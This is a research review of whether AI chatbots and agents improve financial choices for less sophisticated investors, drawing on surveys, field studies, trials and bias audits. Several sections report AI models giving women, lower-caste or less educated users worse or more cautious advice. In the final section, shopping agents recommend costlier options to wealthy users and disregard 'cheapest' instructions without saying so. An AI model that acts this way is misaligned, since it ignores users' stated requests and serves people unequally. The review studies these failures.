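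Low uptake might matter less if employers made robo-advisers the default. Suppose the French employers had enrolled everyone and 85% had stayed, as in the early American studies of automatic enrolment. If the gains per user had been the same, the gap between small and large accounts would have fallen by 1.2 points, or about half. The reduction would probably be smaller, because the volunteers may have been the people who expected to benefit most, and a service that only emails suggestions would do little for employees who never read them.

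## Does AI advice improve the choices of investors who start out worst?

Few French employees accepted the robo-adviser their firms offered. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have attracted users much faster. They have no account minimum or questionnaire, and they answer whatever the user asks. Their advice therefore depends partly on the question, and the user usually has to carry it out.

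### Who asks chatbots about money

*Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026), a press release from the accounting firm EY, reports that 49% of consumers across 23 countries had used AI to support savings and investment decisions in the previous six months. In the US, the market research company J.D. Power found in July 2025 that 51% of consumers had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months. The figure was 53% in March 2026, according to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Financial Advice Sought By Financially Stressed*.

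Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports a much lower figure from a study by Gallup and the investment firm Edward Jones, which found that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. J.D. Power asked a broader question, which may explain some of the difference. Under that question, someone who asked a chatbot how credit scores work could count as having received information.

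Many of the financial questions people ask AI have little to do with investing. In J.D. Power's March survey, 41% of consumers said they had asked AI about saving strategies and 37% about credit scores or credit cards. Good advice on paying off a high-interest credit card could be worth more to someone in debt than a better portfolio, but studies of investors don't measure that benefit.

In the surveys, younger people use AI more. About one in four Gen Z adults and millennials in Gallup's US sample had used it for financial guidance, compared with 7% of baby boomers. EY found the highest use among Gen Z, university graduates and full-time workers.

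They disagree about whether people in financial difficulty use it more. Gallup and Edward Jones classified people by how well their finances supported the life they wanted, not by income. Among Americans who had sought guidance, the shares using each source were as follows.

| Source of guidance | Financially stressed (%) | Financially fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 21 | 15 |
| Professional adviser | 14 | 60 |
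| Family | 43 | 19 |
| Friends | 28 | 13 |

Financially stressed people were more likely to have asked AI than a professional adviser, so chatbots may already be filling part of the advice gap. J.D. Power, however, found that financially healthy consumers were among the most likely to ask AI. It classed 69% of consumers as financially unhealthy (vulnerable, overextended or stressed), so unhealthy consumers would still make up most of the people asking unless more than about 85% of healthy consumers had asked.

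A survey for Evergreen.ai, which sells AI financial advice, found that users tended to be wealthier. *Clients with advisors more likely to act on unchecked AI answers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 64% of people with a financial adviser had asked an AI tool about money in the past year, compared with 39% of those without one. Among those who had asked, 42% of people with an adviser had acted on an answer without checking it, compared with 14% of those without one. The survey did not test whether people who checked answers could tell good ones from bad ones.

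Users' own accounts are mixed. In a 2025 survey by Intuit Credit Karma, a personal finance company, two thirds of people who had used AI for financial advice said they had followed it, and 80% of those said it had helped. More than half of users also said they had made a poor decision or mistake because of it, according to Fortune's *80% of millennials and Gen Z who used AI for financial advice* (2025). The same person could report both, and neither answer shows whether they ended up better off than they would have been without AI.

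### What investors bought after they started asking

In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) used records of investors' behavior rather than a survey. The records came from Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. Baldinger could match investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' later trades and holdings. She worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and reports no financial interest in it.

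Before the study, it was unclear how the assistant would affect people's investment choices. It might teach them to diversify, or it might make researching companies so easy that they bought more individual stocks. It might also have no effect if it only agreed with what they already believed.

*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) summarises what the AI assistant recommended in about 70,000 exchanges with investors. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their prompts, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When a prompt did not mention a particular stock, about 90% of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

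People who use an AI assistant may differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups directly could mislead. Baldinger therefore used staggered difference-in-differences, a method that relies on investors having started at different times. It compares how an investor's purchases changed after they started with how other investors' purchases changed over the same months. For example, if new users raised the share of their purchases going into index funds by 10 percentage points while the others raised theirs by 2.4, the estimated effect would be 7.6 percentage points.

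The assistant raised index funds' share of new purchases from roughly 33% to 41%, an increase of about 23% over the earlier average. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The change appeared in the month people started using the assistant and was still there nine months later. Investors also paid lower fund fees, and the part of their purchases' volatility that came from individual companies rather than the whole market fell by 11% to 14%.

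As a result, return loss fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points a year, and by 1.01 points in less diversified portfolios. On $50,000 of investments, these reductions are worth about $215 and $505 a year in expected return. The average improvement nearly equals the 0.44-point gap that von Gaudecker found between Dutch savers with weak and strong numeracy who decided alone.

The larger figure warrants some caution because very concentrated portfolios often become less concentrated anyway, for instance when an investor adds new savings. The estimate is convincing only to the extent that the comparison investors had equally concentrated portfolios.

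### An accidental experiment

The method can also make an AI assistant appear to have caused a change that the investor already planned to make. For example, someone who decides to sort out their finances might start using an assistant and buying index funds in the same month.

A second test came from a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each user's question. In December 2025 the platform rewrote these instructions to encourage recommendations of specific investments, and in January 2026 it reversed the change. Gupta reports that the share of answers that explicitly recommended buying something rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of investors' purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points while the new instructions were in place and fell by 8 points afterwards.

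Investors did not choose when this happened, so a sudden resolution to sort out their finances could not easily explain it. Seasonal habits could still be a factor, because many Americans sell losing stocks for tax reasons in December and add to retirement accounts in January. But those habits would have had to produce a rise and a fall that happened to match the two changes in the instructions.

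The test also shows that the platform could change what its customers bought within weeks by changing the assistant's instructions, which customers would not normally see. This helped them because the assistant mostly recommended cheap, diversified funds. Nothing in the test suggests that they would have resisted recommendations for expensive ones.

### Why investors followed the advice

Baldinger's investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying an investment within ten trading days of receiving them. Fewer than 2.5% of the German brokerage's customers acted on the free advice they were offered. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers answers given to people who had asked a question, while the second covers everyone who received an offer. Some of Baldinger's investors may also have been about to buy anyway.

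Gupta thinks people followed the assistant's advice mainly because it could see their portfolios. It could refer to an investor's own holdings when explaining why a fund would help, and investors were more likely to follow answers that did this. Other personal details, such as the investor's preferences, had no detectable effect. Newer models made better use of the portfolio data because they could handle more text at once.

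This evidence is weaker than the evidence that the assistant changed what people bought, because nobody randomly varied how much the answers said about an investor's portfolio. Investors who ask detailed questions about their holdings may get more personal answers and may also be more willing to trade. The size of the recommended changes could also matter, since the German advice required large changes all at once, while someone using an assistant can buy one fund and ask another question later.

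If Gupta is right, a chatbot that has no information about a user's investments should be less persuasive. Users could type in their holdings, but a novice may not realise that this would help.

### Who the study leaves out

Everyone in Baldinger's study had chosen to use a wealth-management platform and had investments to link to it. The study therefore provides no evidence about people who hold only cash. They may have much more to gain, but they would first have to open an investment account and accept the risk of investing.

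Poor diversification is also a weak predictor of other investment mistakes, as the Swedish data showed. Some investors with concentrated portfolios may have been wealthy, well-educated people who liked picking stocks, and they may have understood the assistant's reasoning better than a novice would.

The advice was concentrated in a few funds, and 54% of the recommendations were for one of them, Vanguard's VTI. VTI owns shares in thousands of American companies, so it is a well-diversified choice for a person who previously owned five stocks, though it leaves out foreign companies. Gupta worries more about models giving very large numbers of people the same advice. He suspects that this advice came from Reddit, which has a large community of Vanguard enthusiasts. If so, its quality depended partly on which investors happened to write a lot online.

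### The same kind of model as a stock picker

Other researchers got much worse recommendations from similar models. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several LLMs and found that they favoured large companies whose shares had already risen. Whether the models recommended a company depended largely on how much media attention it received. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) reports that the researchers wanted to know what an untrained household investor would get, rather than a professional who could refine the question.

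According to *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, the researchers began in August 2025 and tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ChatGPT 5.0 typically recommended about 20 stocks and put 18% to 20% of the money in the chip maker Nvidia. The median Gemini portfolio held only four or five stocks. Semiconductor companies made up 41% of the recommended portfolios on average, and the average beta, or sensitivity to market movements, was 1.6.

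To see how expensive this could be, suppose the share market earns 5 percentage points a year more than cash and has a volatility of 20%. A portfolio with a beta of 1.6 would then have an expected return 8 points above cash and a volatility of 32% from market movements alone. If concentration in a few companies raised its total volatility to 40%, an index investment scaled up to the same volatility would have an expected return 10 points above cash. The investor would give up 2 percentage points of expected return a year, nearly five times what Baldinger's investors saved on average.

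The portfolios beat the S&P 500 by 1.7 percentage points over six months. But compared with stocks of similar size, price and recent performance, their advantage shrank to 0.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. A novice who compared the portfolios only with the index would have concluded that the advice was good.

The results probably differ from Baldinger's mainly because of what the researchers asked the models to do. In one request, they asked for a portfolio of stocks that would beat a market index over the next year. An index fund cannot do that, so the request ruled out the advice most of Baldinger's investors received. In the other, they asked the models to actively manage an existing portfolio, which encourages trading. ChatGPT 5.0 replaced about 3% of its active portfolio each day and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 9%.

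Models have done better when the request described an investor instead. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models for portfolios to suit 64 investor profiles, which differed in risk preferences, home country and investment experience. The advice was generally suitable, and the portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. However, some models showed home bias, putting too much of the portfolio in the investor's own country.

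The information the models had about the user may also matter. Baldinger's assistant had portfolio data and a company's instructions, whereas Carlin and colleagues gave their models no details of a client's circumstances and no reason to doubt the request. In their early tests, changing the prompt's tone or exact wording made little difference, but *AI Financial Advice* finds that the prompts people write for themselves do affect the advice they get.

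Someone who asks an open question about their savings will therefore probably hear about index funds, while someone who asks for winning stocks may get a list of companies in the news. Investors with concentrated portfolios seem especially likely to ask for winning stocks, since many of them picked their stocks by looking for winners. But the less diversified investors in Baldinger's study improved the most, so requests for winning stocks did not cancel out the benefit, at least on that platform.

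Skilled users can also limit the damage by specifying a range for the portfolio's beta, which few novices would know to do. When Carlin and colleagues told the models to keep beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the models mostly complied but stayed near the top of the range.

### Evidence from randomised trials

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose whether to use AI, but few report results by financial literacy. The trial in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close because it compares people who started with more and less efficient portfolios. The participants were 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 with workplace pensions.

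Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, chosen at random, and could revise their own. One AI portfolio was aggressive and concentrated, and the other was cautious and more diversified. Both came from models current in spring 2024.

To measure how much the advice mattered, the researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where 0 was the cautious recommendation and 1 was the aggressive one. People who saw the aggressive recommendation chose final portfolios that were, on average, 0.37 higher on this scale than those of people who saw the cautious one. For example, if the aggressive recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into risky products than the cautious one, the final portfolios of people who saw it would have had about 15 points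 more in those products on average.

About 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about halfway. A short explanation of the recommended portfolio made no detectable difference. This is compatible with Gupta's account, because the explanation did not discuss the participant's own portfolio.

Participants whose starting portfolios were less efficient than the recommended one revised more than other participants, but they did not end up significantly closer to it. Those who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better changed it as much as anyone else, but less of the change was in the direction the AI had suggested. Overconfidence may reduce the benefit of AI advice even for people who are willing to revise their choices.

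The trial is less favourable to AI than Baldinger's study. Which recommendation people saw affected how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. However, every participant received AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether any of them did better than they would have without it. Participants also saw one fixed recommendation and could not ask questions about it.

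Aamodt et al. (2025), in *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, registered a trial in which participants play an investment game designed to reveal whether they sell winners too early and keep losers too long. One group has no AI, a second can ask ChatGPT anything, and a third also gets pre-filled prompts that explain the game and update ChatGPT after each round. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much of the benefit depends on knowing what to ask, which matters most for novices.

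### Effect on the gap between investors

Baldinger's estimates imply that AI advice could narrow the gap in return loss even if better investors use it more. If the less diversified portfolios, which improved by 101 basis points, made up a third of her sample, the other two thirds would have improved by about 14 basis points, given the average improvement of 43 basis points. Less diversified investors would then have gained about seven times as much per user, so the average gap would narrow unless more diversified investors were more than seven times as likely to use the assistant.

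Differences in uptake that large seem unlikely among people who already invest. Baldinger cites surveys in which 54% to 70% of investors had used AI for investment information or decisions. In Evergreen's survey, people with an adviser were only about 1.7 times as likely to have asked AI about money as people without one. But most people in these surveys probably used general chatbots that could not see their portfolios, and their gains may have been smaller than those of Mezzi's customers.

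The gap between investors and people who hold only cash could still widen if AI improves investors' returns by 43 basis points but doesn't persuade anyone to start investing. A chatbot can explain how to open an account as easily to someone with $200 as to someone with $200,000, but Baldinger's data cover only people who have already opened one.

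## Do less skilled users get worse results from the same AI?

A chatbot's financial advice depends partly on how the user asks for it, so the same model can give much better advice to one person than to another.

Less skilled users may get worse results because they ask worse questions, for instance by leaving out a debt that should change the answer. A model may also answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking, for instance by giving more cautious advice to someone who states their gender or writes an awkward sentence. Economists call differences in what people ask "demand" and differences in how the adviser answers "supply". Better questions would fix a demand problem, but only the model's developer can fix a supply problem.

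### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane, de Silva, Lin and Akuzawa studied both possibilities in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts for an LLM: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the next year, and one asking how to invest their savings. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who followed an LLM's advice every year from age 22. Each year, the simulation gave each person a random prompt from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced its figures with the simulated person's own. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model when they ran the analysis, answered in up to 200 words. A smaller model turned the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then randomly drew the year's pay,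 job changes and investment returns, which set the person's finances for the next year.

In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 of after-tax income wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings, and asked where to put money as interest rates fell. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, a separate account for fun, and regular investments in cheap index funds. The smaller model translated this advice into saving $17,845 that year, including $12,445 put into shares.

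Following the advice moved most people towards what economists recommend. A third of the survey respondents held no shares, whereas nearly all the simulated people came to hold some. Shares made up about 30% of the average respondent's savings, compared with around 65% for the simulated people, who held them mostly through diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, but nearly every simulated person had more than that by age 30.

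These improvements depend on people following the advice for decades. When the researchers applied one round of advice to respondents' actual finances, the average proportion held in shares rose by only about 5 percentage points. Real users also follow advice less consistently than simulated ones. Baldinger's investors acted on only 36% of the answers that recommended buying something.

Some of the advice was also crude. When simulated people lost their jobs, GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about half, roughly as much as their income had fallen, even if they had savings to draw on. In retirement, 98% of its recommended withdrawals were no more than 4% of savings a year. That limit is a popular rule of thumb, but it leaves many people spending less than they could afford.

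### Results for less skilled users

To compare groups of users, the researchers reran the simulation with prompts from only one group at a time. Pay, job losses and investment returns were the same in every run, so any difference in results came from what people had written and how GPT-5.2 answered.

| Who wrote the prompts | Compared with | Wealth at 60 | Average proportion in shares | Total saved |
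|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | 4.1% lower ($46,000) | 1.6 points lower | Slightly higher |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower ($100,000) | 0.4 points lower | 4.3% lower |
| Women | Men | 4.1% lower ($60,000) | 2.9 points lower | Almost the same |

The percentages come from the logarithm of wealth, so they don't exactly match the dollar amounts. They are also uncertain. A March 2026 draft of *AI Financial Advice* reported the same wealth gap for financial literacy with a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%.

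People with low financial literacy gave less information about their finances and so received less personalized advice, according to *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), an article from Stanford's business school. GPT-5.2 made up for some of what people left out. For example, 84% of its answers discussed keeping money easily available, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it.

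In any one year, chance affected the advice more than financial literacy did. When the researchers sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the proportion it recommended putting in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, about four times the literacy gap. But these random differences tend to average out for someone who asks every year, while a consistent gap between groups builds up.

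The gaps between groups are also small compared with how much the advice would change most people's finances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with low financial literacy hold 20% of their savings in shares and people with high literacy hold 40%. If both groups followed the advice for life, they might hold about 64% and 66%, so the difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 2. How much it would really shrink depends on how differently the two groups invest now and whether they are equally likely to follow the advice.

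### Is holding fewer shares a worse outcome?

Advice that leads to less wealth is not necessarily worse, because shares are risky and some people have good reasons to avoid them. If people with low financial literacy worry more about losing money, a good human adviser would also recommend fewer shares. When prompts mentioned the user's attitude to risk, the proportion GPT-5.2 recommended putting in shares was about 2 percentage points lower than in otherwise similar cases.

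Even if GPT-5.2 misjudged what these users wanted, a small error would do little harm. Suppose someone should hold 65% of their savings in shares, and that shares have a volatility of 20% and an expected return five percentage points a year above cash. Holding 1.6 points less in shares would reduce the expected return by 0.08 points a year but also reduce risk. Under the mean-variance formula that robo-advisers use, the net loss is about 0.001 points a year, or 50 cents a year on savings of $50,000.

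The harm would be much greater if the average gap came from a few people who held no shares. If one user in forty held none and everyone else held 65%, the average allocation to shares would also be 1.6 points lower. That one user would lose about 1.6 percentage points of return a year after allowing for risk, or roughly $800 on $50,000. The average gap could reflect either situation, but only the one in which a few people hold no shares would be a serious failure for unsophisticated users.

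People who were new to AI advice ended up with less wealth mainly because GPT-5.2 told them to save less, and this may not have been a mistake either. It told users in general to save more than they should under standard economic theory. That much saving would make sense only if people valued spending next year about 3% more than the same spending today, and economists usually assume they value it less. By that standard, advice to save slightly less was an improvement. However, the researchers suggest that ambitious targets may be useful because people tend to fall short of them. If so, a lower target could leave some users saving too little.

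### Does the model treat men and women differently?

The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.2 gave different answers to identical questions. They took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

change in proportion in shares = a × (a woman wrote the prompt) + b × (the label said "woman") + average for people of similar age, income and employment

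The estimated effect of what women wrote (*a*) was −0.96 percentage points, and the estimated effect of the gender label with the rest of the prompt unchanged (*b*) was −0.54 points. About two thirds of the combined 1.5-point difference therefore came from what people wrote, and about one third from how the model responded to their stated gender. Blumberg reports that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", while men more often used words such as "portfolio", "equity" and "crypto".

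These estimates cover a single year's advice and the effect of an explicit label, so they do not show how much of the 4.1% gap in wealth at 60 comes from each cause. A similar test for financial literacy would be difficult because users rarely state how financially literate they are. A model could still infer it from vocabulary or spelling. If it then gave simpler or more cautious advice, the effect of that inference would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a poorly written question.

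Other researchers disagree about whether models discriminate by gender. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 LLMs from five companies prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds, and newer and more complex models did this too. But *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* found no evidence of gender discrimination in its 32 models.

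The amount of information in the prompts may explain the disagreement. Foltyn and Olsson found that the gap shrank, but did not disappear, when the prompts included more about the investor. The 32-model study used detailed investor profiles, which left less for the models to infer from gender. A gap of one or two points is also easy to miss when the same prompt can produce quite different answers.

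If this explanation is right, vague questions also increase the risk of stereotyping. Someone who writes "I am a woman with some savings, what should I do?" leaves the model to guess much more than if she had stated her income, her plans and how much risk she can afford. People with low financial literacy tend to provide less information, so they may be more exposed to a model's assumptions even if it has no particular bias against them.

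Leaving out one's gender may not prevent this. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) asked GPT-4 for financial advice in prompts that named a stereotypically male or female profession but not the user's gender. In a summary of the work, *Is Chat-GPT's Financial Advice (Unintentionally) Gender Biased?*, Etgar and Oestreicher-Singer report that users with "feminine" professions got less risky advice in a more simplified and patronising tone. GPT-4 is several generations old, but any model that adapts to its user can infer things from indirect clues.

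In *AI Financial Advice*, adding "I am Black", "I am Asian" or "I am White" to a prompt had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2's recommendations. The researchers warn that developers may have trained the model to ignore such explicit statements, and that it could still respond to clues such as names or dialect.

Human advisers also treat men and women differently, in a way that is more clearly harmful. *Gender differences in financial advice* examined minutes from about 27,000 adviser-client meetings. It found that advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women, even after adjusting for risk, and gave women fewer discounts on the same fund. A cautious portfolio may suit the client, but paying more for the same fund benefits only the seller. Women with more financial aptitude rejected the recommendations more often, so the less knowledgeable women were probably the ones who paid more.

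### Education, caste and class

Gender is a poor proxy for sophistication, but a few studies have varied education or social class instead. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model it tested performed somewhat worse for users with less education or weaker English. Performance fell most for users with both. Anthropic's Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often. One possible cause is that developers train models on human ratings, which may depend on who seems to be asking the question.

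The models in that study are now obsolete, and later audits of financial advice have mostly tested the effect of gender, so it is unclear whether current models still do this. The closest recent evidence is probably the literacy gap with GPT-5.2. It suggests a milder problem, because people with low financial literacy got more cautious advice, but the advice still included building up savings and buying diversified funds.

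A larger audit, also of an older model, covers education and caste in India. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) contains 31,734 responses from GPT-4o about invented people. In each response, the model gave financial advice and estimated the person's wealth, income and savings before and after following it. The sum of the three estimates after advice was 47% higher on average for men than for otherwise identical women. For people from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for groups that Indian society once treated as untouchable, the sum was about 114,000 rupees lower than for people in the General category.

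These figures are guesses about hypothetical people, so they don't measure what anyone would gain or lose by following the advice. A few very large guesses also inflated the averages. The median total after advice was only 20% higher for men, and the median wealth before advice was the same for both sexes.

Some of the guesses may reflect real inequality. GPT-4o estimated the average uneducated person's wealth at about 52,000 rupees before advice and 80,000 after, compared with 204,000 and 266,000 for a college graduate. The uneducated person's wealth therefore grew by about 54%, compared with 30% for the graduate, although the graduate gained more rupees. If a model correctly guesses that someone is poor, it might give them more suitable advice or set their goals too low.

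The content of the advice is therefore more informative than the sums. Mahajan used an LLM to compare the responses and found that GPT-4o more often steered men towards investing and starting businesses, and women towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial education. However, a simple keyword count showed little difference in how often the topics came up, so the advice probably differed in emphasis.

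The gender gap in total resources fell to 8% when Mahajan included the person's home district in the prompt. Everyone in that test was 25, while the other tests covered ages 18 to 70 and found the widest gaps among the oldest people. Some or all of the fall may therefore have come from the change in ages, rather than from the extra information reducing stereotyping.

A user's social class may also affect whether a model's advice challenges their choices. For *Life's Big Decisions in the Age of AI*, Ngangoue, Schotter and Wang (2026) asked ChatGPT for advice on decisions such as whether to marry, have a child or get more education, and varied the social and economic background in the prompt. The advice tended to confirm the choices low-income people already make, but encouraged high-income people to reconsider theirs.

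Confirming a user's original choice does no harm if the choice was good. But people usually get advice from friends and neighbours in similar circumstances, so a chatbot could be especially useful to someone who knows nobody who has chosen differently. If ChatGPT mostly repeats what low-income users would have heard anyway, they gain less from it than high-income users do, even when none of its advice is wrong.

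### Can better prompts close the gap?

If much of the problem comes from the prompts people write, better prompts should help. Choukhmane and colleagues tested this by replacing respondents' prompts with one of their own. In it, they listed the simulated person's full financial details, stated assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser trained in financial planning.

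The expert prompt improved the advice. People cut their spending less after losing a job and spent more of their savings in retirement. In the March draft, the share of retirement withdrawals at or below 4% of savings fell from 98% to 9%. However, GPT-5.2's advice still rarely included rebalancing existing investments.

Adding the missing information explains only part of this improvement. In a separate test, the researchers kept people's own prompts but added all the missing financial details and asked GPT-5.2 for exact amounts. The share of withdrawals at or below 4% fell only to 92%. Most of the improvement in retirement advice therefore seems to have come from how the expert prompt described the task and its assumptions. As Choukhmane told MIT Sloan, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is." An app that automatically added a user's account balances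 would not have been enough to produce the full improvement.

Delegating a task to an agent can require more communication than asking for advice. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. The participants generally completed the simple tasks they were given, but often misunderstood what the agents could do and struggled with the amount of text the agents produced. They also had to trust the agents without being given much reason to, and the agents were poor at recognising their own limits. Agents have improved greatly since then, which may have solved some of these problems, but a more capable agent still has to find out what its user wants.

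### Showing an agent what you want

People who can't describe their preferences may still reveal them through their choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's 13 choices and another copy the written instructions. Both copies then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

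Claude's predictions were right 65% of the time when it had no information about the participant, 71% when it read the written instructions, and 74% when it saw past choices. As few as two past choices could be as useful as the instructions if they came from pairs where the better option was not obvious.

The participants' instructions were less useful mainly because people had trouble writing them. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, an agent that read them predicted correctly 73% of the time, about as often as one that saw the choices directly. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' own. But model-written instructions are not always better. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, its instructions led to correct predictions only 71% of the time.

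Some participants had more trouble than others. Ellis and Huang counted how often each person's choices violated expected utility theory, the standard economic account of consistent choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so the theory predicts that the person's preference will not change.

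The two agents did about equally well for people who never departed from the theory. Each departure reduced the accuracy of the agent that read instructions by 4.1 percentage points, and that of the agent that saw choices by 2.6. For people with four departures, this implies accuracy of roughly 61% for the agent that read instructions and 68% for the agent that saw choices.

Some economists regard these choices as reasonable responses to risk, so the people who make them are not necessarily unsophisticated. But their preferences may be more complicated and harder to put into words. Written instructions also came closer to matching past choices for participants who felt more comfortable with AI, which fits the finding that people new to AI advice got different results from experienced users.

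Participants could not tell which agent would serve them better. When they had to pick one to act for them, 56% of those for whom one agent was more accurate picked that agent, which was not significantly different from chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were wrong. Those who picked the agent that read their instructions thought it was more accurate, but on average it was less accurate. Letting users choose how to instruct an agent will therefore not reliably match them with the method that suits them.

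An agent that learns from past choices can also learn the user's mistakes. The lottery experiment could not reveal this problem because Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the participant chose, whether or not the choice was wise. That is reasonable when choices reflect a taste for risk, but not when they reflect mistakes. If a saver has always bought whatever recently went up, an agent trained on those trades could learn to do the same. The people who have made the most mistakes would then gain the least from an agent that imitates them.

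Giving a model both past choices and instructions might help, but models differ in how they resolve conflicts between the two. When a participant's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A saver who tells an agent to stop chasing returns, but whose account is full of such trades, could get different results depending on which model the agent uses.

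## Who pays when an AI agent does not act in its user's interest?

Even a user who writes an excellent prompt can get a poor result if the agent pursues something other than the user's interest. Human advisers did this by recommending funds that paid them commission, and fund companies did it by filling target-date funds with their own products. AI companies have also begun to earn money from advertisers, and some agents favour expensive products even when nobody has paid or asked them to.

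Whether the least sophisticated users lose the most depends on how the agent fails its users. It might steer them towards expensive products, overstate its confidence, promote products for pay, or agree with their mistakes.

### More expensive options for richer users

*Et Tu, Brute?* describes about 325,000 trials of how AI agents shop for people of different means. The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex, half of them wealthy and half struggling financially. They also varied the users' jobs, health, neighbourhoods and recent life events. They asked 13 models to find each user a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan in Colorado and a PhD programme in computer science.

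Wealthy and struggling users made identical requests, and the agents chose from the same 200 options at the same prices. In most trials, the agents could look up the user's profile or read some of the user's emails. Nobody told the agents to consider wealth.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users than to struggling ones in every type of purchase for which they gave enough valid answers. The table shows the difference in average recommended price for some of the models.

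| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

More capable models were not reliably better, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps overall. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but hardly changed its flight recommendations, so an agent can have evidence that a user is rich without acting on it.

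These gaps could mean that agents overcharge the rich or that they find bargains for the poor. To tell which, the researchers compared the recommendations with those the agents made when they knew nothing about the user. Personal information raised the average price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for struggling ones. For insurance, it raised the average price by $172 a month, or about $2,064 a year, for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 a month for struggling ones, a drop that could be due to chance.

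The extra money bought wealthy users benefits such as better cabins, direct flights and fuller insurance cover. Some might have chosen these anyway, and the study did not measure whether they would have been happier with the cheaper options.

The misalignment was clearer when users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to struggling ones. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 followed the instruction much better, with gaps of about $20 between the two groups. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

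Asking for a flight under $200 worked better than asking for the cheapest one. It nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Few users would guess that the wording matters so much. The researchers suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" based on its estimate of what the user can afford, whereas a number leaves less room for interpretation.

Users could also try to hide their wealth, but they would have to hide the right information. Blocking the agents' access to financial details almost eliminated the gap. Blocking employment details did not, and it raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. Letting an agent read fewer emails could also widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 when it could open two emails and $59 when it could open all ten, perhaps because the agents opened the financial emails first.

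This kind of steering probably costs sophisticated users more on average, because the agents responded to signs of wealth and wealthier people tend to make fewer investment mistakes. But the agents did not respond to signs of skill, so someone who has just inherited a large sum and has little experience managing it could also pay the higher prices without thinking to set a limit.

### Does cheaper insurance save poorer users money?

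Cheaper flights usually save people money, but cheaper insurance may leave them with bills they can't pay. The agents tended to recommend plans with lower deductibles to wealthier users. A deductible is the amount a patient pays for care before the insurer starts to contribute. The example below uses invented prices and assumes the insurer pays everything above the deductible.

| | Cheaper plan | Fuller plan |
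|---|---|---|
| Premiums for the year | $2,400 | $4,200 |
| Deductible | $7,000 | $2,000 |
| Total cost with no medical care | $2,400 | $4,200 |
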